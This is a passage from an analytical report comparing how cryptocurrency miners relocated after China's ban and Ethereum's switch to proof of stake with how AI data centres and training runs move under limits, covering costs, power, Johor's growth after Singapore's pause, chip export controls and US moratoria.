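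Many owners used their GPUs to mine another cryptocurrency after Ethereum's switch. George and colleagues estimate that the hashrate of five other coins jumped by a total of 245 TH/s, about 30% of Ethereum's earlier 830 TH/s. They conclude that the move to other coins cancelled about 30% of the switch's effect, but call this a rough approximation because hashes for different coins take different amounts of work.

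The same GPU computes hashes at different speeds for different coins, so their hash rates can't be compared directly. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) adjusts for this using the speeds of 12 popular GPUs on each coin. A GPU that makes 100 Ethereum hashes a second typically makes about 194 for Ergo but only 48 for Ravencoin. After this adjustment, the computing power that other coins had gained peaked at no less than 41% of Ethereum's old total, on the day Ethereum stopped using mining. By 1 March 2023, that share had fallen to 12%.

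The 30% also includes Litecoin and Dogecoin, which people mine mainly with ASICs and for which Kiffer and colleagues found no noticeable gain. Without those two coins, and with the conversion applied, George and colleagues' figures give about a fifth. That is a plausible average for the first month, since the peak lasted only a few days.

Most of the GPUs left again because mining the other coins didn't earn enough to keep them running. The computing power on Ethereum Classic, the largest alternative, rose from about 50 to 308 TH/s, so more than six times as much was competing for the same number of new coins. The coin's price also fell. Neumueller reports that daily revenue per million hashes a second dropped from nearly 1.4 cents to just over 0.2 cents before the end of September. Five months after the switch, miners of the main alternatives earned about an eighth of what Ethereum miners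 had earned for the same work.

Bitcoin was not an option. According to Neumueller, one of the best GPUs would have needed about two weeks to mine one cent's worth.

**Work outside mining.** Nobody has measured what happened to the rest of the GPUs. Neumueller says many appeared on the second-hand market. Some owners rented theirs out through online marketplaces, and two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, used GPUs for AI and other high-performance computing. Both companies reported large losses, so the new work did not make up for losing Ethereum mining. The 12% excludes any electricity that GPUs used for these jobs.

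Ju and colleagues treat Ethereum's switch to proof of stake as further support for their hypothesis, because the network's entropy rose by about 1.26 bits and nearly 700 more validators took part. These increases show that more people can join a network when they don't need mining hardware, but they don't measure how quickly owners of idle GPUs found other work for them.

### Three ways out of a restriction

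The mining cases suggest three things that someone can do when a restriction stops a machine from doing its job.

| Way out | Example | What it requires | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the machine | Bitcoin miners leaving China | A site abroad with power | Months |
| Rent another machine | Solana validators leaving Hetzner | Spare capacity and a willing supplier | Days to weeks |
| Change the machine's task | Ethereum miners using GPUs for other coins | Other work that pays enough | Hours |

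GPUs have little advantage over ASICs when an owner wants to move them, because both need a building and a power supply. Their advantage is in the other two options. Cloud companies already rent out GPUs for many purposes, so a developer who loses access to one site may find chips elsewhere, though a large training run needs far more chips than Solana's validators needed servers. George and colleagues also expect AI hardware to be easier to redeploy than mining equipment.

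Whether redeploying chips undermines a restriction depends on the restriction's purpose. A ban meant to save electricity fails if GPUs switch from mining Ethereum to mining Ravencoin, because they keep using power. But if a government wants to stop large AI training runs, owners can comply by using the same chips for permitted work. Those owners should also be less desperate to leave than China's Bitcoin miners were, since their chips can still earn money at home.

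Owners can switch GPUs back to mining just as quickly, which is a drawback for the government. An inspector who finds a hall of running Bitcoin ASICs knows they are mining, but if the hall is full of GPUs, the inspector has to find out which task they are running and keep checking.

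## How an AI training site differs from a mining site

A GPU can change tasks within hours, but an AI training site is much harder to replace than a cryptocurrency mining site. A new training site costs many times as much per megawatt and needs a different kind of building. Its owner also loses far more money for each month the machines are idle.

### What each site costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a typical large site costs $44 million per megawatt of server power, with $30 million going to computing hardware and $14 million to the building, cooling, electrical equipment and land. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* gives a range of $40 million to $50 million per megawatt.

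Mining sites are much cheaper to build than AI training sites. Bitmain's 2021 quote for a North American mining site works out at about $0.37 million per megawatt, if each machine draws 3.25 kilowatts. Even if construction prices have doubled since then, the building for an AI training site costs nearly twenty times as much per megawatt.

The gap in hardware cost depends on the bitcoin market. In the boom of October 2021, Bit Digital agreed to pay about $65 per terahash per second. At that price, a megawatt of machines that use 20 J/TH would have cost $3.25 million, about a ninth of the cost of the AI hardware. At the revenue of late November 2026, the same machines would earn about $0.4 million over five years after electricity costs, so few buyers would pay much more than that unless they expected bitcoin to recover.

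Electricity makes up a small part of an AI site's costs. Epoch AI models a one-gigawatt American site at $8.5 million per megawatt a year, including the cost of capital. The model assumes that servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

1 MW × 71% × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh = $591,000 a year

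That is 7% of the total. The Cambridge survey of miners put electricity at 81% of costs, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the survey's leaves out the cost of the machines. Including the cost of the machines, spread over five years, and of the buildings, spread over ten, would lower electricity to about two-thirds of a mine's costs, which is still far above 7%.

AI companies can therefore outbid miners for power almost anywhere. If the price of power doubled, the AI site's total costs would rise by 7%, but a mine with 20 J/TH machines would spend $43 on electricity for every $26 it earned.

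### Cooling, weight and links between chips

A Bitcoin mining machine weighs about 14 kilograms, and most models cool themselves with fans. A worker can carry one to a shelf and plug it in. AI hardware, by contrast, comes in racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack, which is a little over 2 metres tall and holds 72 GPUs. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as thirty mining machines and about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre.

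Fans can't remove that much heat from such a small space. Instead, coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to large chillers outdoors. The IEA considers cooling systems difficult or expensive to change later, so builders have to plan for them from the start. A rack can also weigh more than a pick-up truck, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, so a floor that supports shelves of mining machines may not support AI racks.

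Mining machines work independently, and each needs only a low-bandwidth connection to its pool. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so engineers pack them close together and join them with fast links. Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. A developer could split a run between several smaller sites, but every link between sites adds something that can fail. Epoch AI expected most companies to keep training at single sites until about 2027.

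Miners can switch off whenever power is scarce. The firms in the Cambridge survey cut their consumption by 888 GWh in 2023, roughly 1 to 2% of a year's use. A training run can also stop and resume later from a saved copy of its progress, but pausing is expensive because the hardware costs so much. A mine's load is also steady, while an AI server's load repeatedly swings by more than half its rated value within a second, according to the IEA. A weak grid that can supply a mine might therefore not cope with an AI site of the same size. Operators install batteries to smooth these swings.

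### Suppliers, licences and useful life

AI computing is concentrated in far fewer places than cryptocurrency mining was in China, which had more than 100,000 miners in 2021. The 86 sites tracked in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026.

Both industries depend on a few suppliers. Cambridge Judge Business School found that Bitmain had 82% of the market for mining machines and that the top three makers together had over 99%. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that has been in short supply since late 2025. The IEA cites analysts who think factories can make enough for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Some of Bitcoin's recovery in 2021 came from new machines, but an AI developer that lost its chips would have to compete with every other buyer for replacements.

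AI chips may also need a licence to cross a border. In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. For Chinese miners moving to America in 2021, the main obstacle at the border was a tariff.

A mining machine lasts two to five years. Nobody is sure how long AI hardware will stay useful. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs $13 billion a year if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A two-year wait for a new building would use up most of a three-year life. An owner facing that wait would probably do better to sell the chips or rent them out, and order newer ones for the new site.

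### A 100-megawatt example

In this comparison, a mine and an AI site each have 100 megawatts of machines, and moving either one leaves its machines idle for six months. The mine's machines use 20 joules per terahash and together run at 5 exahashes per second. The mine pays $45 per megawatt-hour for electricity and earns $26 a day for each petahash per second, the rate in late November 2026. The AI site matches Epoch AI's figures, and its revenue just covers its costs.

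When a site stands idle, its owner loses the revenue but saves the electricity. For an average month, the loss is:

mine: 5,000 PH/s × ($26.00 − $21.60) × 30.4 days = $0.67 million

AI site: ($850 million − $59 million) ÷ 12 = $66 million

The freight figures use the air rates that Chinese miners paid in 2021 and assume 1,000 AI racks of 2 tonnes each.

| | 100 MW mine | 100 MW AI site |
|---|---|---|
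| Hardware value | $40m ($325m at the 2021 boom price) | $3,000m |
| New building, cooling and power equipment | $37m | $1,400m |
| Revenue per month | $4.0m | $71m |
| Loss per idle month | $0.7m | $66m |
| Air freight | $4m to $8m | $19m to $37m |
| Power-price saving that would justify a move to a ready site | 0.3 cents per kWh | 19 cents per kWh |

The last row spreads the cheaper freight rate and the six idle months over three years of electricity use. A miner who can rent space elsewhere should move for a saving of at least 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 cents if the miner has to build the new site. This fits the seasonal moves inside China. For the AI site, the saving would have to be more than twice the whole price of its electricity, so even free power would not justify the move.

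A ban changes the calculation about moving because the machines will sit idle whether or not they move. The AI owner then has more reason to restart than the mine owner, because it stands to lose about a hundred times as much each month. Air freight would cost about 1% of the value of the AI hardware, compared with 10 to 20% for the mining machines. But restarting is harder for the AI owner, because the AI racks need a $1.4 billion building with liquid cooling, while the mining machines can run in a shed or a shipping container.

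The gap is a hundredfold partly because mining earned so little in late 2026. At July 2021 rates, 100 megawatts of average machines lost about $10 million for each month they sat idle, so the miners who left China had a much stronger incentive to avoid downtime than the mine in this example does. By early December 2026, when revenue was below $20 per PH/s, that mine would have saved money by switching off.

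The $66 million figure also applies only if the chips sit idle, so the loss is much smaller if the ban allows other work. A developer that trains its own models may have no monthly revenue from the site and instead loses time, which is harder to price.

### Turning mines into AI sites

Since 2024, companies have been converting mines into AI data centres. In mid-2024, the firms in the Cambridge survey still used 98% of their power capacity for Bitcoin. By the following spring, some large miners were moving into AI. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Rising Cost Is Fueling the AI Exodus* (2025) lists IREN, which paused its mining growth at 52 EH/s to concentrate on AI cloud services, and Galaxy Digital, which planned to mine less and host servers for CoreWeave, a GPU rental company.

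Outside investors then began buying into mining companies for their sites. Amir (2026) reports in *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* that the developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a major stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets. AiOnX plans to turn the miner's sites into AI facilities for large cloud companies.

According to the website Stacked Bitcoin, AI companies wanted miners' land, power contracts and substations. They could reuse little else. An air-cooled hall full of shelves lacks the cooling, internal power distribution and network that AI racks need, so the buyer still has to spend most of the $14 million per megawatt. Since a whole mining site costs about $0.37 million per megawatt, reusing one can't save much money. The benefit is an approved grid connection, which might otherwise take years to get.

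The rest of the work can go quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI built two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, neither of which had been a mine. Epoch AI cites a report that xAI built the first, Colossus 1, in 122 days after hearing that the job would take two years. For Colossus 2, xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts running six months later, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, started from open land. Epoch AI puts its cost at $32 billion and its construction time at about two years, with some 3,000 workers on site in July 2025.

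A converted mining site with a working substation could probably match xAI's build times in Memphis if the money, chips and builders were available. But xAI builds unusually fast, and Epoch AI notes that the company may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them.

### The fall in Bitcoin hashrate in 2026

Mining was also shrinking because bitcoin's price fell from $126,000 in October 2025 to around $60,000 in February 2026, while energy costs stayed the same. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) reports that revenue per unit of hashrate had already hit a record low by December. Most of the listed miners in the data had total costs higher than their revenue.

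Revenue from AI and similar computing rose 52% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second at listed miners that report it separately, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* (2026). Over the first half of the year, the listed miners that TheEnergyMag follows lost an estimated 56 EH/s, or 15% of their hashrate, while the whole network lost 10%.

Comparing listed miners with everyone else gives a rough way to separate the two causes. A loss of 56 EH/s at 15% means that the listed companies started with about 373 EH/s. If the network started at about 1,030 EH/s, it lost 103 EH/s in total:

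everyone else's loss = (103 − 56) ÷ (1,030 − 373) = 7%

Low revenue affected all miners. If it alone had reduced the listed companies' hashrate by the same 7%, they would have lost about 27 EH/s. The other 29 EH/s they lost, a little over a quarter of the network's decline, is an estimate of the effect of AI. At the Cambridge survey's figure of 28.2 J/TH, mining at 29 EH/s takes about 0.8 GW.

The estimate of the AI effect could be too low, because listed miners tend to have newer machines, which should have helped them survive low prices, and because some private miners also converted sites. It could be too high if listed companies sold working machines to private miners, because that hashrate would have stayed on the network.

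The two causes also reinforce each other, because a miner who earns almost nothing from bitcoin gives up little by handing the power to an AI company. By late November the network's hashrate had returned to about 1,033 EH/s, although bitcoin's price was no higher than in February, apparently because other miners had replaced the lost capacity.

### How long a new AI site takes

Construction is now fairly quick. Epoch AI says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. SynMax, which sells satellite tracking of construction, followed 138 American projects due in 2025. Its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) found that the median build time was five months shorter than in SynMax's earlier data. Mines went from land clearing to a first structure faster than any other type of site, though the sample included few of them.

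Getting power can take much longer than building:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Colossus 1, whole project | 122 days |
| Colossus 2, warehouse purchase to first 200 MW | 6 months |
| Large American sites, start of construction to 1 GW | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Delivery of a transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| Delivery of a gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Grid connection in many places | Up to 5 to 10 years |

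These times are compatible because developers order equipment and apply for power long before they break ground. They also look for sites that already have a grid connection, or they generate their own electricity. The plan for Abilene was to start on gas generators and connect to the grid later. But the IEA calculates that a site relying on gas needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, and turbines are scarce.

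In Texas, requests to connect large users to the grid grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. The state's record demand at that point was 85 GW. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) reports that Oncor, the utility serving Dallas, had requests for 293 GW of data centres and 4 GW of crypto mining at the end of September 2026. Oncor's peak load is 33.3 GW.

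Developers will never build most of the capacity they have requested. Some ask for power in several places and use only one. SynMax counted nearly 600 American projects, totalling over 30 GW, that were supposed to open in 2026. It now expects about 200 to open, totalling about 10 GW. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) adds that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, threaten even projects backed by big technology companies. Speculative requests still delay the serious ones behind them because the grid operator has to study them all. The IEA estimates that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

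### What could be ready abroad on the day of a ban

Suppose the United States, which has about half the world's data centre capacity, shut down a one-gigawatt training site. If factories make enough memory for 25 GW of AI servers a year and half of those servers go to other countries, about 1 GW of new AI capacity opens abroad each month. The displaced developer would need all the capacity that opens abroad in a month, and other customers have presumably booked most of it.

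Moving all American AI computing would be far harder. Epoch AI expects it to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, equal to about two years of growth in the rest of the world. Few countries could supply that much power. 30 GW is about 2.5% of China's average generation, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. A country with enough electricity can still lack chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

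The quickest option would be to rent chips that are already running abroad. The next quickest would be to use data centres that are only partly full. The IEA says operators often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first and add servers gradually, so some have spare power from the start. A foreign mining site has a substation, but the developer would still have to build almost everything else. Even the fastest American projects took about a year to build a gigawatt of capacity on open land.

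Distance from customers would rarely limit the choice of site. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs around 10 seconds to write a long answer. AI companies still build near cities. The IEA found that 19 of 21 very large American sites were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

### Who gains when a site shuts down

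When a cryptocurrency mine closes, its income passes automatically to rival miners, but no other AI developer receives a payment when a government halts a training run. Competitors may eventually win customers if the halted company's models fall behind. But a ban on training doesn't switch off existing models, so customers have no immediate reason to leave. Competitors would also need to find more chips and power, which are both scarce, to take advantage of the halt.

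The theory that all banned mining reappears elsewhere therefore doesn't apply to training runs. How much training moves depends on what the halted developer and its competitors decide to do. Less could move than in mining, because training has no fixed payout to restore activity to its old level. More could also move. Extra miners reduce one another's pay, but nothing comparable limits what a developer can gain by building the leading model while a strong rival is halted.

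Chip supply is the closest parallel to Bitcoin's fixed payout. While memory factory capacity limits chip production, any chips that developers in the restricted country stop buying will probably go to buyers elsewhere. Those buyers could then expand sooner than planned, even if the halted developers moved none of their racks. The effect would be weaker if the developers kept buying chips for work the ban allowed.

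## Whether data centres and AI training have already moved in response to limits

Limits on data centres and AI chips have already sent some construction and AI training across borders. After Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor built almost as much capacity as Singapore has. Chinese companies have trained AI models in Malaysia on chips they can't legally import. In the United States, more than 300 local bans on new data centres have delayed few projects so far.

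China's mining ban cut the power to machines that were already running. Singapore and the American towns restricted only new building, and the American chip controls restrict exports. Neither of these kinds of limit left owners with idle machines to ship abroad, so these cases show how building plans and computing jobs move, but not how machines do.

### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

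Singapore imports its water and power, and by 2019 data centres were using 7% of its electricity, according to Fortune (2025). The government stopped approving new data centres but passed no law against them. BeBeez's *The past, present, and future of Johor* (2025) reports that developers discovered this when they could no longer get permits. Several agencies confirmed the pause only in late 2020. Singapore lifted it in January 2022, but Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) notes that the government remained selective about new projects.

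Johor is across a 1-kilometre causeway from Singapore. The table shows operating capacity, measured as the power available to servers. The first Johor figure comes from W.Media's *Johor* (2024), and those for 2023 and 2026 come from Yaacob's *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (2026). The mid-2024 row is from Cushman & Wakefield's *Asia Pacific Data Centre H1 2024 Update* (2024), and the 2025 figures follow from BeBeez and Yaacob. Singapore's latest figure is from TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026).

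| Date | Johor | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | 10 MW | – |
| End of 2023 | 94 MW | – |
| Mid-2024 | 231 MW | 985 MW |
| January 2025 | 397 MW | 1,072 MW |
| July 2025 | 487 MW | – |
| End of 2025 | about 900 MW | – |
| Mid-2026 | 1,110 MW | 1,118 MW |

The consultancies behind these figures count capacity differently, which probably explains part of the jump in late 2025. The figures for 2023 also conflict. Lim, in *Johor's data centre boom*, reports 200 MW in Johor late that year, although both that figure and the 94 MW come from Cushman & Wakefield. The lower figure fits better with the firm's estimate for all of Malaysia, which was 350 MW in mid-2024 after growing 80% in six months. That implies the whole country had only about 194 MW at the end of 2023, so the 200 MW may be the national total.

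Much larger numbers for Johor include unbuilt projects. DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) gives a total of nearly 1,600 MW, most of it still under construction or in planning. Electricity contracts also overstate current use. In December 2024, 38 Malaysian projects had contracts for up to 5.9 gigawatts (GW) but were drawing only 405 MW.

Johor took more than five years from the start of Singapore's pause to reach the data centre capacity that the pause blocked. Lim says that Singapore needed more than a decade to build 1.4 GW, which is at most 140 MW a year. (Cushman & Wakefield's figure is lower because it leaves out data centres that companies run for themselves.) At 140 MW a year, a pause of up to three years blocked about 420 MW. Johor passed that level in the first half of 2025.

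According to BeBeez, the area around Kuala Lumpur took much of the overflow before Johor did. But even if every data centre in Malaysia had been a project displaced from Singapore, they would not have replaced 420 MW by mid-2024, at least four and a half years after the pause began. The shortage itself was shorter than that, because a project refused in 2019 would have taken a year or more to build even if it had been approved.

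Construction was only a small part of the delay. Princeton Digital Group, a Singapore-based developer, started building a site in Johor in July 2023, had power in March 2024 and opened 60 MW that July. W.Media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI* (2025) mentions another developer that builds in eight months with prefabricated parts. Johor could probably have grown much earlier if enough customers had wanted the space.

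The 420 MW is only 38% of the capacity Johor had by mid-2026, so Singapore's pause can't explain most of the growth unless the AI boom would also have made Singapore build much faster. Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026) calls Johor the overwhelming beneficiary of the pause and puts the investment it attracted at $35 billion. But most of the capacity opened after Singapore had lifted the pause and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Fortune reports that Malaysia received more than $10 billion of data centre investment in 2023 and three times as much in 2024.

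Malaysia also made itself more attractive by introducing tax breaks in 2022. In August 2023, its power company, Tenaga Nasional, began offering data centres a grid connection within 12 months instead of the usual 36 to 48. Building a megawatt of data-centre capacity cost about $8.5 million in Malaysia and $11.2 million in Singapore, according to Lim. These advantages would have drawn some projects to Malaysia even without Singapore's pause on new data centres.

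The early tenants suggest a mixture of displaced and new demand. Most of the space in late 2023 went to Sea, a Singaporean internet company, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Sea may plausibly have moved demand from Singapore to a neighbouring country. ByteDance could have rented in several countries, and its demand for AI computing was growing anyway.

Little seems to have left Singapore itself. Its data centres were 99% full in mid-2024, and their capacity has grown since. An analyst told Lim that work which can't tolerate a few seconds of delay would stay in Singapore. Singapore's dense network connections are a more likely reason for this than distance, because a signal crosses 60 kilometres of optical fibre in about 0.3 milliseconds.

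Johor has become stricter with data centres, as Kazakhstan did with cryptocurrency miners after its mining boom. A state committee set up in June 2024 has rejected 30% of applications, and in late 2025 the state banned the two most water-intensive kinds of data centre. In February 2026, Malaysia's prime minister said that approvals for data centres not used for AI had already been limited for one to two years.

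Johor has still kept growing, as Ethiopia's mining did after the country froze permits. Johor's operating capacity rose by 24% in the first half of 2026, and its capacity under construction nearly doubled, from 315 to 602 MW.

The pressure on data centres in Johor is also milder than it was on miners in Kazakhstan. The 19 operating sites have approval for about 21 million litres of water a day, or 1.05% of the state's treated supply, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026). The state government denies that they caused the fall in reservoir levels. Some new projects are going to other countries. Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 figures, reported by Yaacob, show 859 MW under construction in Thailand, and the firm says Thailand and Indonesia are taking overflow from established hubs.

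### Dublin and Amsterdam

Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centres for about a year from July 2019. In Dublin, the grid operator EirGrid stopped accepting most new data centre connections around the start of 2022. Each limit covered only one urban area, so developers could look elsewhere in the same country, which was impossible in Singapore because of its size. Existing sites in both places kept running.

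A limit on new buildings also doesn't stop an operator from putting newer chips into an old one. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, lists the AI chips that six large cloud companies offered in October 2023. The Netherlands was the only country outside the United States where customers could rent the H100 from them. The H100 was then Nvidia's most powerful AI chip and had come out after Amsterdam's pause. The chips may have been in another part of the country, but the Netherlands was clearly still getting new ones. Without a count of the projects that Dublin and Amsterdam turned away, there is no good way to estimate how many moved.

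### Chinese AI training on foreign chips

A Chinese company that can't import advanced AI chips can rent them in another country. It sends its code and training data to a data centre there, trains the model and copies it back, so the computing job moves abroad without any machines being moved.

This is possible because customers of a cloud company choose which of its regions, or groups of data centres, will do their work. The main physical task is moving the data. One petabyte (a million gigabytes) sent over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes:

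8 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

In June 2025, according to BeBeez, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese AI companies were flying suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train models on Nvidia chips there. The companies were not named. Johor is about 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, so training work can be moved that far in a day if chips are available at the destination.

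In the October 2023 census, Malaysia had one public cloud region with AI chips, whose best chip was the V100, a model from 2017. Singapore had five such regions, two of them with the more powerful A100. The census didn't count the chips in each region or cover companies' private clusters. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers could move work to Malaysia quickly in 2025 only because other companies had spent the previous two years building there.

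ByteDance is the clearest named example of a Chinese company expanding its AI computing in Malaysia. The Diplomat (2024) reports that it planned to invest about $2.13 billion in an AI hub there, including $320 million for data centres in Johor. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 million per megawatt, the whole sum would pay for about 48 MW, or about a twentieth of a one-gigawatt training site. ByteDance also rents capacity, and BeBeez describes an arrangement in which the American company Oracle serves it using space from the data centre operator DayOne.

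W.Media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up* cites an estimate that DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, two operators that cater to Chinese customers, manage 58% of Johor's built capacity. That share of the 487 MW operating in July 2025 is about 280 MW. If all of it had gone to standard racks, which each hold 72 GPUs and draw 100 kilowatts, the two operators would have had about 200,000 GPUs. This is a rough upper limit, and the number available for Chinese AI training was surely much lower, because the operators have other customers and ByteDance also needs servers for its apps.

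The share of Chinese training that has moved abroad is unknown, but some important work didn't need to move. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, surprised the industry in January 2025 with R1, a model comparable to one that OpenAI had released four months earlier. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says DeepSeek had built a large enough cluster of its own despite the chip controls, though estimates of its size vary widely.

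BeBeez says the suitcase trips broke American export rules but doesn't identify which ones. A chip export licence determines where someone may send the hardware, but a customer who rents a chip in Malaysia doesn't send it anywhere. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues wrote their paper, the American government was still considering whether to restrict remote access for Chinese developers.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have affected this route indirectly. According to Rhodium Group, it would have given 18 countries unrestricted access to advanced chips and capped supplies to most others, including Malaysia. American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. Two months later, Malaysia began requiring permits for moving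 American AI chips. The permits can help stop hardware from being sent on to China, but they don't prevent a Chinese company from using a chip that stays in Johor.

Some restricted chips also reach China through illegal trade, which moves hardware and leaves the work at home.

This kind of move is harder to measure than the mining exodus. No equipment crosses a border, so the move does not appear in customs records. An electricity meter in Johor can show that a data centre is busy, but not who is using it or whether they are training a model. The operator may not know either, if it rents the space to a cloud company that serves the final customer.

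### American moratoria in 2025 and 2026

Local opposition to data centres in the United States grew quickly in 2026. The newsletter Interconnected was tracking 55 active local moratoria in April and 183 a few months later. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to pause construction of large new data centres. The pause is due to last a year. According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), it covers new sites needing more than 50 MW, and large projects in the state were seeking over 12 GW of grid connections at the time. Maine's legislature had approved a statewide moratorium earlier in 2026, but it did not become law.

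These pauses apply to new projects, but a New York bill might also affect existing sites with water-intensive cooling (Burns, 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact*). The bill, which is on hold during the state's pause, would require large data centres to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030.

Texas also ordered a pause in 2026, but officials applied it loosely. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Governor Greg Abbott's order. An automated system kept approving projects for a month, and the state later suspended 17 permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits*. Regulators resumed reviewing applications in November, according to Scripps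 News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). China's 2021 orders to power companies left much less room for mistakes.

The most careful count suggests that most data centre projects went ahead despite local moratoria. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked the affected projects one by one and found that the moratoria were likely to delay only three, with a combined capacity of 2.3 GW. That is 11% of the 21 GW planned in areas with moratoria, and small next to the 38 GW due to open across the country in 2027. The count excludes the Texas pause. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most moratoria miss a project's site, permit or timeline.

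*Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide* (Zafar, 2026) gives the $130 billion figure for a single quarter. If that includes computing hardware, it corresponds to about 3 GW at Epoch AI's costs, close to the SemiAnalysis figure. If it covers only buildings and power equipment, at $14 million per megawatt, it corresponds to about 9 GW. Projects can also stall for reasons other than a moratorium, such as a lawsuit or a shortage of transformers.

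Delays seem to be more common than cancellations. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counts $18 billion of projects that opponents blocked over two years, or 28% of the total value, and $46 billion of projects that they delayed. These totals don't show how many developers built the same capacity somewhere else.

The SemiAnalysis count could also miss developers who avoid a hostile county from the start, since they never have a delayed project there. *Texas Used to Be 'the Best Place' to Build Data Centers* (Martin, 2026) reports that even in Texas, developers now have to win over local communities. Some have presumably chosen other counties as a result, but such moves leave no record.

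It is also too early to see replacements. Data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so a developer that lost its New York project in July 2026 could not expect to open a replacement before mid-2027, even with land and a grid connection ready. Developers also have little reason to start again elsewhere because of a one-year pause, as miners had little reason to leave Iran because of its summer ban.

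Restrictions may soon matter more. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that by 4 November 2026, the day after the midterm elections, American voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control. At least 17 measures were outright bans on large sites, and about 40% of planned American capacity is in states where newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction, according to Stock and Thornton (2026) in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting*.

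If those states stopped all their planned building, the others would have to add 67% to their own plans to make up for it (40 ÷ 60). That is not far below the 85% that mining outside China would have had to grow to replace all of China's share (46 ÷ 54). But the states assumed to stop include Texas, where regulators resumed work on permits two weeks after the election.

### Where the cases agree with the mining record

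The estimates in the table are rough, especially the shares.

| Case | What the limit stopped | Lag | Distance | Share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's mining ban | Running mines | 11 to 12 weeks to regain half the lost hashrate | From next door to another continent | Probably more than half |
| Singapore's pause | New data centres | More than four and a half years to replace about 420 MW in Malaysia | Under 100 km to Johor, about 300 km to Kuala Lumpur | Possibly all, but the AI boom hides the effect |
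| US chip controls | Chip exports to China | Days, if chips are available abroad | About 4,500 km from Beijing to Johor | Unknown |
| US moratoria | New data centres in some areas | At least a year | Unknown | Unknown; about 11% of capacity in affected areas faces delay |

As with mining, rules for new data centres gave existing operators little reason to leave. Johor's rise also resembles Kazakhstan's in that both had cheap power just across the border from a place that had imposed restrictions, and both began to limit newcomers within a few years.

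The main difference between data centres and mining is how fast they moved. Miners relocated half the lost hashrate within a season, while Malaysia took years to add the capacity that Singapore had blocked. This is partly because the restrictions differed. A miner with idle machines lost money every day, but a developer without a permit in Singapore had not yet bought servers and could wait or change its plans.

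Distance mattered more to data centres than to Bitcoin miners. Miners crossed an ocean to reach sites with power, but much of the demand that Singapore turned away seems to have stayed within a few hundred kilometres. Unlike miners, developers had a reason to stay close, because they had customers in Singapore. AI training, like mining, has less need to be near customers, as the Chinese companies' use of chips in Malaysia suggests.

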